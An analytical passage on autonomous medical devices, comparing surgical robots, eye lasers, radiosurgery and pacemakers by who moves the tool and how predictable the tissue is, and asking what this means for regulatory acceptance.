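A doctor supervises each of the three machines, which fits the idea that supervised designs come first. But much of the protection comes before treatment starts. An eye laser fires its pulses too quickly for a surgeon to judge each one. In radiosurgery, a clinician can stop the machine but can't see the radiation reach the wrong spot. The team has to get the plan and the patient's position right beforehand, so the case for accepting these machines doesn't depend on clinicians catching most errors during treatment.

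The examples fit better if we separate who moves the tool from how predictable the tissue is.

| | Tissue holds still and the plan is fixed | Tissue moves and the plan has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon moves the tool | Mako | da Vinci |
| Machine acts by itself | TSolution One, eye lasers, radiosurgery | STAR, so far only in animals |

Machines in three of the four groups have reached patients. A surgeon's continuous control seems to matter most when the tissue is unpredictable, because the surgeon can adapt to what the plan left out. A fixed plan can replace much of that control when the tissue is predictable.

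Gumbs and colleagues cite pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as examples of autonomous devices. These devices sense the heart's rhythm and deliver a pulse or shock when needed, for years, without a clinician present. They aren't surgical robots, and their task is far simpler than surgery because they read only a few electrical signals and have few possible responses. But nobody could watch a patient's heart rhythm continuously for ten years, so requiring such supervision would have made the devices useless. Regulators can evidently accept autonomy when the task is well defined and the alternative is no treatment when the patient needs it.

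The two explanations predict different next steps. If the surgeon's control matters most, the next products should mainly assist with soft-tissue surgery, for example by enforcing boundaries or controlling the camera. If predictable tissue matters most, companies are likely to extend automatic treatment to more operations on bone, the eye and other targets that can be held still. Both could happen, but a robot that sews moving bowel on its own would have neither advantage, so it might not reach patients early even if a surgeon could stop it.
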